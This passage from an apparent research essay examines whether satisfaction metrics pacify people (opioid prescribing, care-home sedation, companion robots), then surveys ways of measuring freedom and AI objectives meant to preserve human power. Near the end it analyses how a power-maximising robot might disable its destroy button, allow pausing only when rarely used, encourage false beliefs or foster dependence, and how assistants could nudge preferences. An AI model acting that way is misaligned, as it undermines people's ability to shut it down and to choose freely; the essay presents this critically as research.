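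Many doctors feared that this rewarded them for prescribing opioids in the middle of an addiction epidemic. Time's *The Obamacare Quirk That Is Fueling the Opioid Epidemic* describes Bill Sullivan, an emergency doctor in rural Illinois. A patient with a long history of opioid prescriptions asked him for a strong painkiller by name, and he refused, which may have cost his hospital money. The risk was smaller than the story suggests. The survey goes only to admitted patients, so someone treated and sent home would never have received it. The sums were also small. By the 2017 payment year Medicare was holding back 2% of inpatient payments, the survey made up a quarter of a hospital's score, and pain was one of the survey's eight topics, so pain decided roughly 2% × 1/4 × 1/8, or about 0.06%, of those payments. Managers who pressured individual doctors over their ratings could still have made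 the stakes feel much higher.

According to *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration*, research on whether opioids improve adult patients' satisfaction ratings is mixed. Some studies link satisfaction to how well doctors manage pain, while others find no link with whether patients got painkillers.

The larger studies of surgery suggest that prescribing more opioids does not make patients more satisfied. One study, described by NEJM Journal Watch, covered 31,481 patients at 47 hospitals in Michigan and sorted the hospitals into fifths by how much opioid medication their patients received after going home. HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores* reports that pain scores were 69.5 in the lowest fifth and 69.1 in the highest. *Association of Postoperative Opioid Prescription Size and Patient Satisfaction* (Fry, Howard and colleagues,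 2021) found that 83% of patients with the smallest prescriptions were satisfied, against 85% of those with the largest, which were thirty times the size. MLO's *Opioid limits didn't change surgery patients' experience, study shows* reports that when Michigan's biggest insurer limited opioid prescriptions, patients got about three fewer pills on average and reported no more pain and no less satisfaction.

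These results come from one state and mostly concern pills that patients took home, whereas the survey asked about pain in hospital. We can also learn little from them about patients who arrive asking for a particular drug. Still, they suggest that software trained on these hospitals' scores would not have learned to recommend larger prescriptions, because larger prescriptions didn't get better scores. If the payments did lead doctors to prescribe more, it was because of what the doctors believed about the survey.

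In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare removed patients' answers about pain from its hospital payment formula. CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" of an effect on prescribing, but that the agency wanted to remove any financial pressure. Hospitals kept asking the questions for a while. This seems sensible, since patients could still report untreated pain and hospitals had no financial incentive to influence their answers. The agency then replaced the questions with ones about how often staff had talked with patients about pain. HFMA (2018) explains that a law on the opioid crisis barred the government from publishing the answers to these new questions. The paperwork on OMB.report records that they were removed under the same law, after which the survey no longer asked whether hospitals were leaving people in pain.

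The rest of the payment scheme did not achieve much either. In 2017, Irene Papanicolas and colleagues found that patients' ratings had improved modestly over the years, but they found no evidence that the payments had caused the improvement. Small incentives may therefore do little good as well as little harm.

### Do satisfied patients live longer?

In *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), Joshua Fenton and colleagues used a national survey of 51,946 American adults to examine whether patients who are happy with their doctors do better. Respondents rated their care overall and how well doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. Over a longer follow-up of a subset of respondents, the most satisfied had a 26%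 higher risk of dying. The researchers adjusted for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier use of health care.

This association doesn't prove that pleasing patients kills them, though commentators often cite it as proof. The study was observational. People with serious illnesses see their doctors often and may come to like them, and a survey can't record everything that makes one person sicker than another. Fenton and colleagues checked for this by excluding people in poor health, and the association became stronger, if anything. But it's hard to see how 9% more spending could raise deaths by a quarter within a few years, so an unmeasured difference in health seems the likelier explanation.

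However, Seth Glickman and colleagues reported in 2010 that hospitals with more satisfied heart-attack patients followed treatment guidelines more closely and had fewer deaths. Satisfaction may therefore accompany better care in some settings and unnecessary care in others. To tell which applies, a hospital must count deaths separately, because satisfaction surveys don't include patients who died.

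### Sedation in care homes

People with advanced dementia often can't answer a survey, so care homes judge their wellbeing by their behaviour. A resident who shouts, wanders or resists being washed takes up a lot of staff time. Antipsychotic drugs, developed for schizophrenia, can make her quieter. In some cases they relieve terrifying hallucinations, but they also let a home manage with fewer staff. Doctors and nurses chose the drugs without any AI system, and they were optimising for calm, which benefited the home whether or not it benefited the resident.

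Antipsychotics are dangerous for people with dementia. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed 17 trials, most of them about ten weeks long, and found that around 4.5% of dementia patients who took newer antipsychotics died, compared with 2.6% of those on a placebo. Clive Ballard and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 165 dementia patients already on antipsychotics to continue or switch to a placebo. After two years, 71% of those who switched were alive, compared with 46% of those who continued. In a report for the British government the same year, the psychiatrist Sube Banerjee estimated that 180,000 people with dementia were taking the drugs in the UK, that at most 36,000 of them benefited, and that the treatment caused about 1,800 extra deaths a year.

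Since 1987, American law has prohibited care homes from drugging residents for discipline or convenience. Yet at the end of 2011, 23.9% of long-stay residents were getting antipsychotics. The Medicare agency started a national campaign in 2012, published each home's rate and later made it part of the home's star rating. By 2018 the national rate was below 15%. In England, the share of people with dementia who were prescribed antipsychotics fell from about 17% in 2006 to 7% in 2011.

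Some of the American improvement existed only in the reported figures. The published rate leaves out residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a recognised treatment. A New York Times investigation found in 2021 that one resident in nine had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with about one in 150 people in the general population. The share of residents with the diagnosis had risen by 70% since 2012, although schizophrenia very rarely begins in old age. Government inspectors reported in 2022 that homes had also been giving more anticonvulsants, which can sedate people too but aren't counted in the rate. The agency has since begun auditing diagnoses and cutting the star ratings of homes that invent them. So this measure, which was meant to protect residents from sedation, also became a target that homes found ways around.

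In a later British trial by Ballard and colleagues (2016), regular prescription reviews halved antipsychotic use. Fewer residents died in homes that also gave them more company and activities. In homes that reviewed the drugs without adding company, residents' symptoms were worse than they would have been otherwise. With less sedation, residents regained some ability to move about and refuse things, but they also needed somebody to respond when they did.

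Of the examples here, care-home sedation is the closest to literal pacification. It doesn't quite fit the definition, because homes mostly had not asked residents how they felt. But it shows the risk of inferring contentment from behaviour, as Dubai's cameras do. A sedated person rarely complains, and software that scored her care by how calm she looked would rate it highly.

### Keeping mothers on the line

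The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers free weekly recorded voice messages about health. Many stop listening, and ARMMAN has too few health workers to phone them all, so it worked with Google researchers on an AI system that optimises the choice of whom to call.

The software estimates how likely each woman is to listen in the coming weeks with and without a call, and ranks the women by how much a call would raise that chance. If a call would raise one woman's chance of listening next week from 80% to 85%, a second's from 30% to 60% and a third's from 5% to 8%, the second woman gets the call. The real system also accounts for later weeks, using a method called a restless bandit, named after the slot machines in a classic problem about how to allocate limited attempts.

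Aditya Mate and colleagues tested the software on 23,003 women in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022). In one group the software chose whom to call, a second group got the same number of calls in rotation, and a third got none. After seven weeks, the drop in listening was about 30% smaller in the first group than in the group that got no calls, while calling in rotation made little difference. ARMMAN put the system into regular use in 2022.

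Listening is a form of engagement, much like watch time, and would be a poor goal by itself. In *Beyond Listenership* (2025), Arpan Dasgupta and colleagues checked whether it led to anything. They report that women in a group whose calls the software had scheduled knew more about health in pregnancy and infancy, and were more likely to take vitamin supplements after the birth. These findings rely on the mothers' own answers, and the study doesn't show that mothers or babies were healthier. The study still goes further than most social media companies have gone in public, because it tests the engagement measure against outcomes the software wasn't trained to improve.

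The effect on freedom looks mildly positive. A woman who knows the danger signs in pregnancy can do more about them, and she can hang up at any time. But the software will keep passing over the third woman in the example, because a call rarely changes whether she listens. She may share a phone with a husband who answers it, or work when the messages arrive. If so, she may need help more than the others do, and a system that ranks women by gains in listening can't detect that need.

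### Robots for company

ElliQ is a tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicine. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to more than 800 older people in 2022. A year later the office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" and said people were using the robot more than 30 times a day.

The 95% probably means that nearly all the users who answered said the robot had helped, since it's hard to believe loneliness itself fell by that much. The users had agreed to have a robot and could send it back if they disliked it, and there was no comparison group. Thirty conversations a day could mean that the robot was good company or that the user had nobody else to talk to, which is the same difficulty as with chat companions.

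Trials of another robot, a furry seal called PARO, have measured more than what people report. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, giving some the working robot, some the robot switched off, and the rest their usual care. Residents paid more attention to the working seal, but the switched-off one gave them nearly as much pleasure, and neither reduced agitation on the standard scale that staff filled in. In a smaller American trial with 61 people, Sandra Petersen and colleagues (2017) found that those who spent time with the seal ended up taking less pain medication and fewer psychoactive drugs. This is a gain in freedom if the robot calmed people as a sedative would but left them awake.

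New York could collect similar evidence on ElliQ by giving the robots to half the people on a waiting list and following everyone on the list for a year. It would need to count visits, phone calls to friends, trips out of the house, falls and hospital stays. It should also ask relatives how often they come, because a daughter who hears that her mother is no longer lonely may decide she can visit less.

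## Ways of measuring freedom

A city would need to measure tenants' freedom as well as their satisfaction to find out whether its housing assistant was pacifying them. Economists and philosophers have mostly tried to measure the options people have, while psychologists ask people how free they feel.

### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options open to a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to accept this measure too:

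- Two people with only one option each are equally free, whatever those options are.
- Someone with two options is freer than someone with only one of those two.
- Giving two people the same new option doesn't change which of them is freer, and neither does taking away an option they share.

If Ann can get to work only by bus and Ben only by car, the first rule makes them equally free. If both then receive a bicycle, the third rule keeps them equal, so bus and bicycle offer as much freedom as car and bicycle. A bicycle alone and a train alone are also equal, and adding a car to each shows that car and bicycle offer as much freedom as car and train. Bus and bicycle are therefore equal to car and train, even though the two pairs share no option. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. The second rule ranks bus and bicycle above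 the bus alone, and adding a car to both shows that three options offer more freedom than two.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the first rule, which treats any two options as equal when each is the only one available. That leaves little basis for ranking sets of options except their number. Foster weakens the other two rules, so that adding a second option need only leave people at least as free as before, and removing a shared option may change who is freer. The only rankings that then satisfy all three rules count options up to some cap and ignore any beyond it.

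The number of options can be a misleading measure of freedom. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare ten ways of walking to work with one way of walking and one of cycling. The second set is smaller but arguably offers more freedom because its options are more diverse. They also argue that someone who can already walk to work gains nothing from the option of going there on one leg.

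### Weighing options by their value

Amartya Sen argues that the extent of people's freedom depends partly on how good their options are. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of a buyer who is offered a second car much like the first "except for a defective gear box". She could reasonably say that her opportunities have not grown.

Sen rejects the usual economic approach, which values a set of options by the best one in it. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), he points out that on this approach a shopper loses nothing if every item disappears except the one she would have bought. By the same reasoning, a tenant who prefers to stay where she is would lose nothing if the city closed its housing transfer list.

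Foster describes ways to combine the quality of a person's options with their number. One is to average the number of options she has with the number of all possible options that her best one equals or beats, counting itself. Suppose a city has three flats, and a tenant prefers A to B and B to C. If she can rent only A, she has one option, which equals or beats all three flats, so her score is 2. If she can rent either B or C, she has two options, and the better one equals or beats two flats, so her score is also 2.

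- If she can have only A, she scores 3 for quality and 1 for quantity, an average of 2.
- If she can choose between B and C, she scores 2 for each, so the average is again 2.
- If she can choose between A and C, she scores 3 and 2, an average of 2.5.
- If she can have only C, she scores 1 for each, an average of 1.

Now suppose the city offers her only C, and its assistant persuades her that C is the best of the three. Her quality score rises from 1 to 3 and her average from 1 to 2, so her measured freedom doubles although she still has no choice of flat. Any measure that values options by a person's current preferences can rise in this way when those preferences are changed, which is the problem a freedom measure was meant to avoid.

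An outsider could value the options instead, but would then have to decide what is good for the person choosing. Fayard and colleagues describe each option by how well it serves several aspects of a person's life, such as health and mobility. They ignore any option that another one matches or beats on every aspect, which removes the one-legged walk without anyone having to rank health against mobility. They still need a value for each remaining option, and someone has to choose how much the less valuable ones should count.

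Another possibility is to say that an option adds to freedom only if some reasonable person might choose it over the others. Gustafsson accepts a version of this idea but argues that it conflicts with other plausible beliefs about the value of choice. Suppose someone must either buy insurance or go without. Reasonable people differ about which is better, so having the choice seems valuable in itself. If free insurance also becomes available, her freedom of choice should be worth no less than before. But every reasonable person would take the free insurance, so having all three options should be worth no more than having free insurance forced on her, which involves no choice.

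Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake, though he accepts that it helps people get better outcomes. Someone who measures freedom by counting options could argue instead that options nobody sensible would take still add something. On either view, a city can have good reasons to protect its tenants' options, but it can't expect a formula for measuring them to fit every intuition.

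### Keeping options open for unknown wants

People also value options because they don't know what they will want later. The American economist David Kreps studied this in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). He assumed that a set of options is at least as good as any smaller set taken from it, and that two sets combined may be better than either alone. If only the best option mattered, the combined set would be no better than whichever of the two sets contained that option. Kreps showed that people with such preferences behave as if they were unsure of their future tastes.

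Suppose a tenant has a 70% chance of wanting to stay in her flat next year and a 30% chance of wanting to move near her sister. Getting what she wants is worth 10 to her, and the alternative is worth 2. If she can only stay, her expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the transfer list lets her choose later, her expected value is 10, so the list is worth 2.4 to her, even though she will probably never use it.

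If the assistant made it certain that she would want to stay, staying would be worth 10 by itself and the list would be worth nothing. A system that makes people's wants more predictable therefore lowers the measured value of their options and could make closing the list look harmless.

To prevent this, the city could fix a broad range of possible wants in advance, including those that tenants had before they used the assistant. Foster describes a ranking in which one set of options offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference a person might turn out to have. This amounts to comparing best options when only one preference is possible, but if every conceivable preference is possible, the ranking can compare two sets only when one contains the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed attaching probabilities to the preferences,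 and Foster notes that if all are equally likely, the result can be the same as counting the options. Counting therefore makes most sense for someone who knows nothing about what people will want.

All these methods assume that a person either has an option or doesn't. In practice, a tenant may be entitled to appeal but lack the willpower to finish a long form. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a blog post, explains the philosopher's proposal to let options belong to a person's set by degrees. A tenant who could easily stay (1), could fairly easily appeal (0.9) and would struggle to move (0.3) would have a total of 2.2. If the assistant then made appealing so daunting that its degree fell to 0.2, the total would drop to 1.5, whereas an ordinary count would remain 3. This comes closer than the other option measures to detecting a loss of inclination. But someone has to estimate the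 degrees, and it may be hard to tell a tenant who finds appeals daunting from one who doesn't want to appeal.

### Freedom as a quantity of possible action

Ian Carter, a British political philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to weight options by their value when measuring freedom. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that it is good to have more of it whatever the particular options are worth. A person who loses the freedom to do something she has no interest in still has less freedom. Measures that weight options by their value do not count this loss.

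Carter identifies actions by where and when they happen, and looks at which ones a person can physically perform together. A woman with £10 may be able to buy a meal or a book, but not both. Identifying actions by place and time also helps with the problem of the ten ways of walking to work, because a bicycle lets a person reach many more places before nine o'clock than another style of walking does.

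Carter told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that liberals need freedom to be an independent standard, defined without reference to wellbeing or utility. He also recalled an East German dictionary that defined freedom as "the recognition of necessity". By that definition, a tenant who accepted that she would never move would be free.

The independence is useful to anyone who suspects that a wellbeing score is misleading, but some important freedoms involve few physical actions. In 1979, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. British drivers had to stop many times a day, so a simple count of restricted actions might rank Albania as freer. A defender of Carter's approach can answer that a government that bans religion usually restricts travel, speech and much else as well. That answer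 works less well for the tenant, because a city can abolish her right of appeal and leave almost all her other possible actions unrestricted. Nobody could list every action open to her, so the city would have to rely on a few indicators, and choosing them means deciding which freedoms matter.

### A slave with a kind master

Philip Pettit's best-known argument for non-domination concerns a slave whose master is kind. The master lets him work where he likes, marry whom he likes and spend his evenings as he pleases. If we counted his options on an ordinary day, he might have as many as a free man. Pettit holds that he is still unfree, because the master could end all this tomorrow without answering to anyone. Unlike the free man, the slave has good reason to flatter his master and watch his moods.

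An investigator could find out that the slave is dominated only by asking who could take away his options and what would happen if that person tried.

Carter told Costella that republicans such as Pettit have not found a new kind of freedom. One argument for this view is that we can already identify what a slave lacks by carefully counting the combinations of actions open to him. A free man can go to market, insult the most powerful man in town, do both or do neither, which gives him four combinations. A slave who insults his master won't get to go to market, so he has only three. On this view, the slave is less free because of how his master would probably respond to some of his actions.

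That works for most masters. But if the slave's master were so gentle that he would put up with any insult, both men would have four combinations, and Pettit would still call only one of them free. The disagreement is then about whether power matters when nobody will ever use it. People who depend on a company or a city can seldom be sure that its power over them will go unused, because managers leave and policies change, so it makes sense to check the power directly by finding out whether people get notice of decisions, whether someone independent can overturn those decisions, and whether people could afford to leave. Pettit has also suggested an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look others in the eye without fear or deference. It describes the ideal well, but a person who has grown fond of a kind master might pass it.

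### Empowerment in bits

Computer scientists have a measure of how much people can affect what happens. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined a quantity they called empowerment, originally for artificial agents such as robots. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states of the world that result. Mutual information is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

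empowerment = the maximum of [*H*(result) − *H*(result, given the action)]

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and four equally likely results have 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one occurred. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might divide its choices among the available actions.

Imagine a woman in a room with four buttons. In each case below, she achieves the maximum by pressing all four equally often.

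| What the buttons do | Uncertainty before we know which she pressed | Uncertainty afterwards | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives a different, certain result | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two give one result and two give another | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| All give the same result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each gives one of four results at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

She has four buttons every time, so counting each button as an option would give 4 in every row. Duplicate buttons and variety she can't control don't increase empowerment, and unreliable buttons reduce it. If she had two buttons that each produced their own result 90% of the time and the other's result 10% of the time, her empowerment would be about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

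Because the definition uses the maximum, it measures what she could do rather than what she usually does. If she always pressed the same button out of habit, she would still have 2 bits in the first case. This protects the measure from changes in her preferences, but empowerment alone would therefore not show that she had become less inclined to use her other buttons.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) identifies two further weaknesses. The measure does not account for the limits of human reasoning, so a tenant who has forgotten that she can appeal has as much empowerment as one who remembers. It also has no clear connection to people's goals. Four buttons that each turn a lamp a different colour give 2 bits of empowerment, and so do four buttons that each secure a different home. Heitzig and Potham therefore prefer to measure which goals people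 could attain.

### Asking people how autonomous they are

Psychologists who study autonomy often use self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It holds that people need to feel that they act willingly, are capable and are close to others. A widely used questionnaire by Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) asks people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" and "Most of the things I do feel like 'I have to'".

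The Relative Autonomy Index asks instead why people do a particular thing. Ryan and James Connell developed it in 1989 with schoolchildren, who rated possible reasons for doing their homework. On a scale from 1 to 4, a child might give these ratings:

| Reason | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll get in trouble if I don't | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| I'll feel bad about myself if I don't | 2 | −1 | −2 |
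| I want to understand the subject | 4 | +1 | +4 |
| It's fun | 3 | +2 | +6 |

Her index is 6, on a scale that runs from −9 to 9. In practice, researchers average several items for each kind of reason.

The index measures autonomy separately from independence. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. People who followed them for reasons of their own tended to have higher wellbeing in all four countries, including when the practice was to put family or group first. Someone can therefore defer to her parents, or to an AI assistant, and still score highly if she believes in doing so.

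Chen and colleagues found a similar link with wellbeing among 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, and it held whether or not students said they wanted more autonomy. These links support the theory that autonomy is good for people. They are weaker evidence that the scales measure autonomy accurately, because cheerfulness may raise both autonomy and wellbeing scores, as with Gallup's freedom question. A scale supported mainly by its correlation with wellbeing may also be a poor check on a city's wellbeing score.

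Combining the reasons into one index can also hide differences between children. A child who rates every reason 1 gets a 0, and so does a child who rates every reason 4, though the first is indifferent to homework and the second has strong, conflicting motives. Francesca Chemolli and Marylène Gagné argued in 2014 that the different kinds of motivation don't lie on a single scale, so researchers should report them separately. Joshua Howard, Gagné and Julien Bureau later pooled 486 samples and found that the kinds do mostly fall in the order the theory predicts, but a single index would still give those two children the same score.

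These questionnaires also can't show where a person's reasons came from. If the assistant convinced a tenant that patience is a virtue, she might say she waits for repairs because she believes in waiting, and her index score would go up.

### Feeling in control without control

People can also be wrong about how much influence they have. In a 1979 study, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students decide, over a series of trials, whether to press a button, watch whether a green light came on, and then estimate how much control they had over it. In some experiments they had none, because the light came on equally often whether they pressed or not. Students who weren't depressed still tended to think they had some control if the light came on often, or if they won money when it did. When they lost money each time the light stayed off, they judged their lack of control much more accurately.

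The depressed students were more accurate throughout, a famous result that later researchers have had trouble reproducing. The effect of frequent success has been reproduced more reliably. It matters for survey measures because a system that gives people pleasant results could make them feel in control without letting them influence anything. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, warn that AI systems could learn to exploit such gaps between the control people feel and the control they have.

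In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar gap in social media feeds. They built an experimental feed with settings that were supposed to change which posts appeared. The settings worked for some people and had random effects for others. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. A user who thinks she chose the wrong setting will probably try another before complaining.

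## AI systems designed to keep human options open

Some researchers want AI systems to increase what people are able to do, whatever those people want. People's wishes change and are hard to infer, so a system that could help without guessing them would avoid a common source of error. It would also have less to gain from changing those wishes. If a benefits office scored its assistant by what claimants could obtain, persuading a claimant to expect less would not raise the score, and would lower it if she then failed to claim.

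### When serving intentions erodes agency

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI system can serve people's intentions faithfully and still erode their agency. They use "agency" to mean having valuable goals to choose from in future and the means to reach them. If a system is meant to find actions that people approve of, simplifying what people want may be easier than solving their problems. This can happen even if the system doesn't seek power or deceive anyone.

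The proposed objective has two parts. The first scores how well an action fits what the person intends. The second adds up the value of each goal open to her, based on how much it would contribute to her long-term wellbeing and whether she could achieve it. Since a large gain on one goal could offset the loss of another, the second part applies a penalty factor to the value of any goal that has shrunk.

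Suppose a tenant has three goals worth 5 each, for a total of 15, and the penalty factor is 0.5. An action that raises one goal to 12 and cuts another to 4 scores 12 + 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 19, instead of 21 without the penalty. But an action that raises one goal to 12 and destroys another scores 12 + 5 + 0 = 17 with or without the penalty, because the factor multiplies a value of zero. This is still higher than the original 15, so the action counts as an improvement, even though Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty to deal with goals that disappear completely. Subtracting a penalty for the amount lost would work better.

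Someone also has to decide which goals are good for people. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, partly because nobody could compute an action's effects on every goal of every person affected.

Their simulations show how a small influence can narrow people's choices. A simulated person chose repeatedly among four actions that had the same average reward. Her valuations of the actions drifted at random, and over 10,000 choices she kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever action it rated highest and nudged up her valuation of that action. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but she ended up choosing a single action almost every time. An AI that knew only her original valuations also narrowed her choices, but by less.

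Small nudges can have this effect because random influences mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a valuation has typically moved by about 100. Over the same period, nudges of 0.005 that always go in the same direction add up to 50. As one action's valuation rises above the others, the AI recommends that action more consistently.

The researchers built the nudge into the simulation, so the result can't show that real assistants have such influence. The AI also wasn't looking for ways to change anyone. All four actions remained available to the simulated person, but she lost the inclination to use them all. Judged by her altered valuations, her rewards were much higher than without the AI, and a satisfaction score would have gone up. Capping how far the AI could shift a valuation preserved the variety in her choices. Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial. An engineer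 would need a way to measure people's valuations before enforcing such a cap on a real assistant.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that doesn't require anyone to judge which goals are good. They define a goal as any state of the world a person might want to bring about, such as living near her sister. Their AI system, which they call a robot, uses one model to predict what she would do if she had each possible goal, given her habits and likely mistakes, and another to predict what would happen as a result. It never guesses which goal she actually has.

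The robot first estimates her chance of reaching each goal, from 0 to 1, with a small discount for delay. It then squares the chances, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives her individual power in bits:

*I* = log<sub>2</sub>(*C*<sub>1</sub>² + *C*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

| Her situation | Sum of squared chances | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can reach any of four goals for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits |
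| She can reach any of two goals for certain | 2 × 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| She has an even chance of whichever of four goals she pursues | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits |
| One of four outcomes happens at random, whatever she does | 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 | −2 bits |

Squaring gives extra weight to reliable options, so two goals that a person is certain to achieve if they try count for more than four that they have a 50% chance of achieving. Heitzig and Potham allow other exponents above 1, but prefer 2 partly because complete control over four outcomes then scores as far above zero as leaving them entirely to chance scores below it.

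Suppose one of the tenant's four certain goals is a successful appeal. If she forgets that tenants can appeal, the model should put her chance of that goal at zero, and her power falls to log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits, even though she still has the legal right. Klyubin's empowerment would not reflect this loss. If she remembers the right but stops wanting to use it, her power stays at 2 bits. The robot therefore gains nothing by talking her out of appealing, which is the measure's main attraction. For the same reason, the measure can't show that someone else has talked her out of it.

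### A total that protects the least powerful

For a whole population, the robot combines people's power like this:

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub>(2<sup>−*I*<sub>1</sub></sup> + 2<sup>−*I*<sub>2</sub></sup> + …)

| First person | Second person | Sum in brackets | Population total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 1/16 + 1 = 1.0625 | −0.09 |
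| 20 bits | 0 bits | Just over 1 | Just under 0 |

The two people in each of the first three pairs share 4 bits, but the total falls as the split becomes more unequal. The person with the least power contributes most to the sum in brackets, so helping her raises the total most. As long as the second person has no power, the robot cannot raise the total above zero by helping the first.

This protects people less well in large groups. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for taking the other's last bit. But three people with 1 bit each have a total of −0.58, and if the robot takes one person's last bit and raises the other two to 3 bits, the total improves to −0.32. Heitzig and Potham's general formula multiplies each person's power by an inequality setting, which is 1 in these examples. A city would have to raise the setting to about 20 to rule out taking one tenant's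 last bit for the benefit of a million others who start with 1 bit each.

Each extra person also lowers the total. It is 2 for one person with 2 bits, but 1 for two such people. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach will raise questions of population ethics when it covers many people.

Finally, the robot combines the population totals expected over time. It gives somewhat less weight to the distant future and avoids plans under which people have much less power in some periods than in others. It usually, but not always, picks the actions that score best. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way because their measure will almost certainly omit some aspects of power, which a robot that always maximised its score could damage.

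### Short menus, confirmations and promises

Heitzig and Potham use small examples to work out how a robot designed to keep human options open would behave. It would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less accurately from long menus. For example, if a woman is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular alternative, she will pick it 90% of the time from a menu of two, but only 50% of the time from a menu of ten.

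| Options on the menu | Chance she gets the one she wants | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.70 bits |
| 8 | 56% | 1.34 bits |
| 20 | 32% | 1.05 bits |
| 100 | 8% | −0.53 bits |

Eight options give her the most power, so the robot would tend to offer about eight. A system that maximised empowerment as Klyubin defines it would offer as many options as it could.

The robot would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%, obeying at once scores 0.891 for reaching the intended goal. Asking for confirmation once scores 0.964 and asking twice scores 0.958, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

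The AI system would also make binding promises, for example by labelling a button with exactly what the system will do when someone presses it. People can plan better when they know how a machine will respond. This result assumes a perfectly rational person who believes the promises, so it is less secure than the other two.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the objective in a simple simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. It learned these steps without being rewarded for any of them individually, because opening the door let her reach many more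 squares.

The test shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a small world. But the test included only one person, so it did not show how the formula balances one person's power against another's. The robot also had no opportunity to mislead her or stop her from switching it off.

### Would people be able to switch it off?

Heitzig and Potham concede that the same objective could produce more worrying behaviour. A pause button gives a person an extra option, but pressing it deprives her of the robot's help for a while, and pressing a destroy button would end that help for good. In their analysis, the robot usually leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot lets her pause it only if it expects her to do so less than about one time in eleven.

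The robot might also give people false beliefs about each other. Neighbours might keep a shared stairwell clean only because each wrongly thinks the others would shun anyone who didn't. If a clean stairwell helps them all reach their goals, the robot has a reason to encourage the mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about others and what its own model predicts.

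Dependence is another problem, because the objective fully counts goals that people can reach only with the robot's help. Someone could forget how to write a letter of appeal without losing any measured power, as long as the robot would write one for her. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham would make the robot plan as if it might break down, or begin working against people, at any time. Helping people could also make the robot more powerful than they are, for instance if it did research for them and only it could understand some of the results.

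Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that all these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they increased human power overall. This argument is hard to accept for the destroy button, because whether people could get rid of the robot would depend on its own estimate of its usefulness, and people most need to get rid of a system when such estimates are wrong. A designer could avoid the problem by putting the button outside the robot's control, but people would then be relying on the button rather than the objective for protection.

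### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied a related idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). These assistants often start well but then write a long block that does the wrong thing, which the programmer has to repair. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

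They reasoned that people have little influence over the future while typing something predictable, so an assistant can take over that typing without depriving them of much influence. To find the predictable parts, they cut off finished programs at random points and had a language model estimate the probability of the text that followed. They kept the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write only that much.

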